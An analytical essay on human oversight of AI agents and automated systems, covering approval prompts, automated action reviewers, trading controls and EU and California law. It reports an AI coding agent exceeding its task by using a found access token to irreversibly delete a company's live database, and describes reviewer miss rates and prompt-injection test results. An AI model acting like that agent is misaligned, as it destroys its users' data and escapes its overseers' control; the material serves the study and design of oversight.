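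The evidence that people stop reading prompts is fairly strong, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker because much of it comes from other kinds of automation, developers' own reports, and tasks such as essay writing. A better test would follow the same overseers for months and check regularly what they catch.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The objection has some support, since users interrupt agents more often as they gain experience and so evidently haven't stopped paying attention.

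The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include breaks, rotating people between tasks, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether the reviewer notices, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Planted errors might also improve attention, if people miss problems partly because they have learned to expect few. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse.

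### Errors that no single prompt would reveal

Even an attentive person can approve a mistake if the prompt contains too little information. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group instead of averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

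Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can shift every label by one video frame, even though the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

A prompt before each command would probably have caught neither error, because reading a file, calculating an average and saving a result are all harmless. Passi and Singh argue that people need to understand the system, see what it is doing and be able to control it before they can intervene usefully. Designers often add a confirmation prompt because it is easier than giving a usable account of the agent's work. A person can then quickly click through the prompt without understanding the action.

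Showing the overseer everything doesn't solve this either, because the log can take too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The laboratory's lead researcher could check the leg data much faster by looking at a graph of the left and right legs, which should move in alternation when a fly walks. The researchers reviewed the agents' work afterwards rather than answering prompts, so their experience shows which errors are hard to see but doesn't show how often people approve them.

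### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

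The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it also allowed deletion. With one request, which took nine seconds, the agent deleted the database and the backups attached to it.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, according to both the company's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) and Tom's Hardware (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*).

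The agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Someone deleting it through the website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, records an earlier case. A customer asks for help after losing a volume on 13 April, and an employee explains that the 48 hours apply only to the website.

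| Safeguard | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Token that can only manage domains | Railway refuses the deletion |
| Prompt displaying the command | A person may stop it, but sees only a volume's ID, not that it holds live data |
| Confirmation sent to a person, naming the live database | A person has a much better chance of stopping it |
| 48-hour delay | Crane cancels the deletion with almost two days to spare |
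| Recent backup stored elsewhere | The deletion succeeds, but PocketOS can restore most of its data without Railway |

The restricted token would have been the best protection because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Crane complained that Railway did not offer tokens limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. The tokens he describes limit a program to one workspace, project or environment. They don't limit which operations it can perform there, so they couldn't allow it to manage domains but not delete data.

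The 48-hour delay would have been the best fallback. Crane responded in ten minutes, far too late to stop a deletion that took nine seconds. With the delay, there would still have been 47 hours and 50 minutes left to cancel it. A week later, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the delay now also applies to deletions made through the programming interface.

Whether an ordinary approval prompt would have helped is harder to judge. Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model acted, but a busy person reviewing the command could easily have made the same guess.

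### Five minutes, then continue

Software needs a default for when nobody answers an approval prompt, and that default varies by product and settings. HiveMQ, whose software connects industrial equipment, lets customers build agents that act on factory data. Under HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a new agent doesn't ask for approval. If a customer turns approval on and changes nothing else, the agent waits five minutes and then acts as if someone had approved.

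| Product and situation | Default on silence |
|---|---|
| HiveMQ, built-in setting | Continues after 5 minutes |
| HiveMQ, recommended setting for high-impact actions | Refuses when the time runs out |
| Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, prompt to a person | Waits |
| Claude Code running with nobody to ask, after repeated blocks | Ends the process |

A prompt that continues on silence only gives the overseer a chance to object, so it brings back the time limit that prompts were meant to remove. With a five-minute limit, the ordinary response of 3 minutes and 20 seconds would arrive in time, but the slow response of 19 minutes would come 14 minutes after the agent had acted. If an agent made a request every five minutes from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. in an empty office, all 168 requests would be approved by default.

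HiveMQ recommends this default only for actions that are acceptable to run without approval. For high-impact actions, it offers a "controlled" setting, under which the agent should act only with explicit permission. But the documentation lists "continue" as the fallback for every setting, so engineers who want the agent to refuse when nobody answers should specify that.

Rejecting a request when nobody answers can also be unsafe, so the default should depend on whether acting or not acting would do more harm. In HiveMQ's example, an agent asks to stop a production line after a measurement fails its quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the software rejects the request and the line keeps running. That may only waste material, but if the fault could injure someone, the line should stop unless a person objects, just as a train stops when its driver fails to respond.

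Waiting for an answer is safer for most coding work, but a developer who leaves an agent running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped at the first prompt. This gives developers a strong reason to turn prompts off, and 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions now start with them off.

### Software that reviews the actions

Automated reviewers answer most of the prompts that would otherwise go to a person. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, allows some actions without review, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A separate model checks the rest in up to two steps. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model reasons about the action before deciding again.

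The reviewer sees what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve. Anthropic published the reviewer's error rates.

| Error | Quick check alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses an action beyond what the user wanted (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
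| Misses an attempt to leak data (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second step greatly reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and the reviewer misses them at the same rate as in real cases. The quick check alone would block about 850 harmless actions and catch 9 dangerous ones. The two steps together would block about 40 harmless actions and catch 8 dangerous ones. A person could realistically look into 48 blocked actions, but not 859.

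The 17 percent miss rate is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up some code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

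When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. These limits spare users many interruptions but also let an agent make several attempts before a person has to step in. If an agent made three dangerous attempts and the reviewer had an independent 17 percent chance of missing each, the chance that at least one got through would be 43 percent. In practice, the chances are unlikely to be independent, since a reviewer that catches one attempt may well catch a similar one.

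Codex has a comparable system, Auto-review. OpenAI reports that sessions using it stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Most actions run inside a restricted environment without review, and Auto-review approves around 99 percent of the rest. Claude Code's human users approve a smaller share, so the approval rate alone is a poor measure of review quality, which depends on how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses.

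In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material that an agent would read. When Codex had full access, 19 percent of attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with about 6 percent under Auto-review. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, and none succeeded with it, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

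Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if they review those changes more carefully than the testers did.

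### Prompts worth reading

People are more likely to read prompts that come rarely. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions taken through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed approval, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need it for about four. At four minutes each, reviewing those would take a person 16 minutes, while reviewing all 500 would take more than 33 hours.

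Picking out the right four is difficult. Anthropic's estimate was made by an AI model from individual actions, often without information about what happened afterwards. At Railway, the same deletion could be undone if made through the website but not if made through the programming interface, and a reviewer could not have told which applied from the word "delete".

The prompt also has to make the consequences clear. For the PocketOS deletion, it might have read, "Permanently delete the live bookings database and its backups?" A person can answer that without technical knowledge and has a good reason to stop and check.

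Frequent prompts can still be useful to beginners, who see each command before it runs and can learn what the agent tends to do. Anthropic found that people approve step by step at first and interrupt more later, which fits this idea but doesn't prove that they learned from the prompts. People who go on to use the tool for hundreds of sessions may have been more skilled from the start.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Developers could relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable. This works better for common actions than for rare ones, because editing a thousand files correctly is little evidence that an agent can be trusted to delete a database. HiveMQ similarly allows customers to relax approval for high-risk actions once an agent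 has a long, trusted record, but advises them never to do so for critical ones.

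## Limits, delays and automatic stops for actions too fast to review

An approval prompt works only when an action can wait for a person. Many share trades can't wait, because prices move within thousandths of a second. Stock markets have therefore long used machines that act faster than their supervisors, and regulators require automatic limits on what those machines may do. The US limits had been in force for about a year when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning of trading.

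### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an old routing function called Power Peg.

| When | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers |
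| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and does not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code on seven of the router's eight servers and misses the eighth |
| 1 August, 8:01 | Staff begin to receive automated e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server sends orders without stopping |
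| Next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven working servers, which activates Power Peg there too |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and the switch still turned it on at the eighth server. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept trading after customers had all the shares they wanted. Knight made over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, while processing 212 customer orders.

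Staff had 89 minutes between the first e-mail and the opening of the market. Knight's systems sent 97 of these e-mails in that time, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short, at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. The account that collected them had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. At the average rate, Knight would have passed that limit in less than a second.

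Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, so a faster alert would not have helped much. They lost time trying to understand the problem. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy, and the account mixed positions from several sources. They misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new code, which made it worse.

Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading without any diagnosis, but Knight had given its technical staff no guidance on when to do that. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause a run unless they can show an alert is false deals with the same weakness. If Knight's loss had grown evenly, the time taken to disconnect would have made this difference:

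| Time until the orders stop | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| 1 second (automatic limit) | $0.2 million |
| 3 min 20 s (the ordinary response in the earlier example) | $34 million |
| 19 min (the slow response) | $194 million |
| 45 min (what happened) | $460 million |

### Checks, alerts and market halts

Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block certain orders before they reach the market, so a person doesn't have to respond to them. These include orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or number of duplicates.

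Knight had checks at earlier stages but too few at the router, the last point before the market. The router's price cap didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it could have exposed the fault almost immediately. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

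Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used leftover test data to generate real quotes. It fixed the system involved but did not check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

The European Union's technical rules for algorithmic trading firms, known as RTS 6, are more specific about time. They require real-time monitoring to produce an alert within five seconds of the event. A firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. If an algorithm repeats a trade more than a set number of times, the system must turn itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. At its average rate, Knight would have taken on about $12 million of positions in the five seconds before an alert, so this automatic cut-off matters more than the alert in such a case. The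 kill function shortens the response but cancels only unexecuted orders, so Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought.

Exchanges also have slower controls that halt trading after large price moves, giving people time to find out whether the news justifies the price. In the United States, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Trading in a single share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds. These halts wouldn't have reliably protected Knight, because a firm can lose a large sum on trades that barely move the market as a whole.

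### What Article 14 requires, and from when

AI law has no equivalent of the five-second alert. The main provision in Europe is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

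- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This slows the response because both reviewers have to finish, whereas in a cockpit only one of the two pilots has to get an oxygen mask on in time. If each reviewer has an independent one in four chance of taking more than ten minutes, at least one will do so in 44 percent of cases. The delay is tolerable as long as the action can wait.

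The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, which were due to start applying in August 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them. A later date, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives as 2 August 2028, covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

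Neither Article 14 nor the non-binding guide to it from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), sets a response time. AESIA says every system needs a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a plan for continuing the work that depended on it. It generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, and advises against relying on someone to reverse actions afterwards.

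The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in EU institutions. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks institutions to measure their operators' average reaction time, cap the workload for each shift and keep operators free of other tasks while they review. The checklist gives no figures. The EDPS also asks institutions to introduce simulated faults regularly and record how quickly and accurately operators respond each time, which would reveal slow responses that an average hides.

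More detail may follow. The Commission planned to develop guidelines on the high-risk requirements during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that a technical standard on human oversight was still a draft early that year.

A single time limit for every system would make little sense, since a benefits decision can wait for days and an insulin dose can't. A regulator could require each provider to state how long the overseer has to respond, the longest they might plausibly take, and what the system does if nobody responds. The word "effectively" in Article 14 arguably implies such a calculation already, because nobody can oversee a system that has done its harm before they can stop it.

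Many AI agents will fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but list only other obligations for coding agents. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would probably not have needed a stop button under Article 14.

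### California's attempt to require approval

SB 833, a bill that California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, would have gone further by requiring approval in advance. It covered state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). According to BillTrack50's *CA SB833* (2025), agencies would have had to monitor the AI in real time and approve its actions before it carried them out, with some exceptions.

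The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 in June 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB833*, 2025), but it stalled in the Assembly, where it was held in committee on 13 August 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025). The two-year legislative session has since ended, so SB 833 cannot become law unless someone reintroduces it. In February 2026, McNerney proposed a narrower bill, SB 1011. It would require human oversight when utilities use AI in their electricity or gas systems, with people involved in high-risk decisions (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026).

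Exceptions matter a great deal in a law like SB 833 because some actions can't wait for human approval. Approval suits a plan to change which power stations run tomorrow. But equipment on a high-voltage line has to disconnect a short circuit within about a tenth of a second, and waiting for approval would allow the damage the equipment exists to prevent. Utilities already leave that action to automatic devices, using fixed settings that engineers choose and test in advance.

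### Six ways to change the margin

Designers of AI agents can give human overseers more time to respond, help them respond faster, or prevent the harm without anyone responding. The table applies six proposals to Knight's failure.

| Proposal | Main effect | What it could have meant at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pacing | Lengthens the time available | The new code waits until a second technician has checked all eight servers |
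| Holding one action | Lengthens the time available | The eighth server waits while the other seven trade |
| Real-time failure detection | Shortens the response, or removes the need for one if it triggers the stop | The router stops when it sends far more orders than customers placed |
| Narrow permissions | Removes the need for a response | The $2 million limit blocks further orders |
| Staged release | Lengthens the time before the full harm | A few customers' orders go through first |
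| Undo | Lengthens the time available | Little, because other traders have already bought or sold the shares |

Deliberate pacing means choosing when an agent works freely and when it stops for a person. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that picks a software component, then builds and tests other parts around it. By the time a developer sees the result, changing the component means redoing much of the work. The agent could instead pause right after choosing the component, but if it pauses too early, the developer may not know enough to judge the choice.

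Whether a pause saves time depends on how quickly the developer answers. Suppose the agent picks the component five minutes into an hour's work, and the developer would reject one choice in ten. Without a pause, the agent has to redo up to 55 minutes of work in one case out of ten, an average of up to 5.5 minutes. Pausing is worthwhile if the developer gives the ordinary response, which takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds, but not if the developer gives the slow response, which takes 19 minutes. Even the slow response may be worth waiting for if the wrong choice could cause serious harm.

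Reichel and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal. They base it on 20 publications about slower software development, most of which assume that people write the code themselves. They plan to compare pauses with continuous monitoring and with review after the work is finished.

A less disruptive arrangement is to hold one risky action while the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on it. If the agent has 40 minutes of such work left, even a 19-minute wait doesn't delay it. But it is hard to know which work is independent. An agent waiting for permission to delete old files might meanwhile write a report that assumes they are gone. It might also look for another way to do what it has asked permission for, so the hold has to cover every way of getting the same result. The situation can also change during the wait, so the software should check that the action still makes sense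 before carrying it out.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, develops a similar idea for systems in general. He argues that people should usually be able to intervene without ending the whole process, whereas an emergency stop ends it. A driver whose car is parking itself might pause it until some small children have passed, steer for a moment, or tell it to keep further from a tree. In his scheme, the intervention ends after a set time or event, so nobody has to remember to switch the automation back on. This is convenient for parking but risky after a serious fault, because the system could restart while nobody is watching. The European trading rules are safer in that case because they keep the algorithm off until a person restarts it.

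If real-time failure detection only alerts a person, it shortens the time needed to notice a failure but not the time the person takes to respond. Manheim and Homewood classify anomaly detection as oversight that can prevent harm only when someone also has a control to use. Connecting the detector directly to an automatic stop removes the wait for a person, but then every false alarm triggers an unnecessary stop.

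Narrow permissions don't depend on detecting anything. Nannini and colleagues argue that software outside the model should enforce them, because instructions to the model are not a secure barrier. Two shops run by Anthropic's Claude show what such limits can prevent. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude sold metal cubes below cost from a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Months later, an improved version at the *Wall Street Journal* gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A payment system that refused any sale below cost would have stopped both the cube sales and the console giveaway, but blocking the fish order would have required a list of permitted products.

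Someone has to foresee the need for each limit, and that gets harder as an agent's work becomes more varied. Manheim and Homewood say that limits can replace human oversight only if designers can formally describe the system and every situation in which the limits must hold. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent that may read customer records and send email could leak the records.

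Staged release exposes a few users or accounts to a change before the rest. Knight installed its code in stages, on a few servers at a time, but customers could not use the new function until 1 August, so the stages did not test it with real orders. A small trial can also miss rare faults. A trial of 1,000 cases has only about a 10 percent chance of showing a fault that affects one case in 10,000.

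An undo option gives people time to respond after an action, as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions does, but only if the system can restore everything the action changed, including copies and later work based on it.

### The cost of false stops

The commonest objection to automatic stops is that they misfire. How much this matters depends on what a false stop costs. If a stop would prevent the harm completely, it is worth making when:

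chance of harm × cost of the harm > chance of no harm × cost of a false stop

Suppose the harm would cost $10,000. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the type of stop matters.

| Stop | Cost if it is false | Worth making if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one action | $10 | 0.1% |
| End one agent's task | $500 | 5% |
| Shut down every agent in the company | $100,000 | 91% |

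A detector that pauses single actions can therefore be wrong hundreds of times for each real problem and still be worth having, while one that shuts down the company has to be right almost always. This is a reason to let weak signs trigger small pauses and stronger evidence trigger larger stops. Reactor designers accept some unnecessary automatic shutdowns for the same reason.

People may still switch off a system that interrupts them too often, whatever the calculation shows. For a system that warns of failing pumps, Herrmann suggests that the operator temporarily raise the warning threshold, then check old cases to see whether the system would still have caught the real failures. A company could test an agent's stops against past incidents in the same way, though it may have had too few serious incidents to learn much. If the stops are frequent and justified, the agent itself is the problem.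 The EDPS checklist says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until someone has fixed it.

### Delays that cost too much and halts that do harm

Companies use agents largely because they are fast, so waiting for people can remove much of their value. Suppose an agent does in 10 minutes what takes a person eight hours. One 19-minute wait raises the agent's total to 29 minutes, almost three times as long. With ten such waits, it needs 3 hours and 20 minutes, and with 25, it is slower than the person. A few well-chosen delays are therefore practical, but a delay before every step is not. Holding only single actions while the agent continues with other work can reduce the time lost to waiting.

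Competition makes the objection stronger, because a company that adds delays may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that binds every company reduces this problem. Rule 15c3-5 applies to all brokers with direct access to the market, so none can lawfully gain an advantage by skipping the checks.

A halt can also cause harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and on 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. The two limits were so close together that the first halt probably encouraged panic instead of giving people time to think.

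Software can do harm by stopping halfway. An agent that halts after taking money from one account, but before paying it into another, leaves the books wrong. Banks' databases avoid this by treating both steps as one transaction, which either finishes or changes nothing. Article 14 also requires the system to halt in a safe state. For an insulin pump, this might mean returning to a low, steady dose that a doctor has set in advance, because some patients fall seriously ill within hours without insulin. Designers have to decide what the safe state is for each task before they build a stop button. For a few tasks, such as defending a network during an attack, the safest choice may be to continue with tighter limits.

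Some actions can't be undone. AESIA advises against relying on later reversal for high-risk systems because their effects on people's rights can be hard to repair. An agency can pay a wrongly refused benefit months later, but by then the family may have lost its home. Designers can sometimes delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible. An email program can hold a message for 30 seconds before sending it, and a bank can schedule a payment for the next day. Actions that can't be delayed this way need advance approval or a limit that prevents them. If neither is practical, the agent shouldn't have the power to take them.

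### Blame without power

A company can also name an overseer mainly so that someone is responsible when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against adding a human to deflect accountability. It quotes Elish's view that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute.

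The EDPS report gives an example from Poland of overseers whose authority was hard to use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a less clear case. The safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But it also found that Uber had done too little to prevent inattention, a predictable problem in a job that consisted of watching a mostly reliable machine. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

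The EDPS checklist recommends giving overseers "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator halt the whole system without fear of punishment. It also recommends investigating root causes after a failure instead of looking for a scapegoat. These measures help with pressure from managers, but they don't help an overseer who has three seconds to do something that takes three minutes. Before blaming an individual, a company should have to use records of how long its overseers actually take to show that a competent person could have responded in time.

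Responsibility can also go to the people who decide how much time overseers get. Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply, and a chief executive can pay for better ones. But the certification can become a formality. Five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error that nobody noticed.
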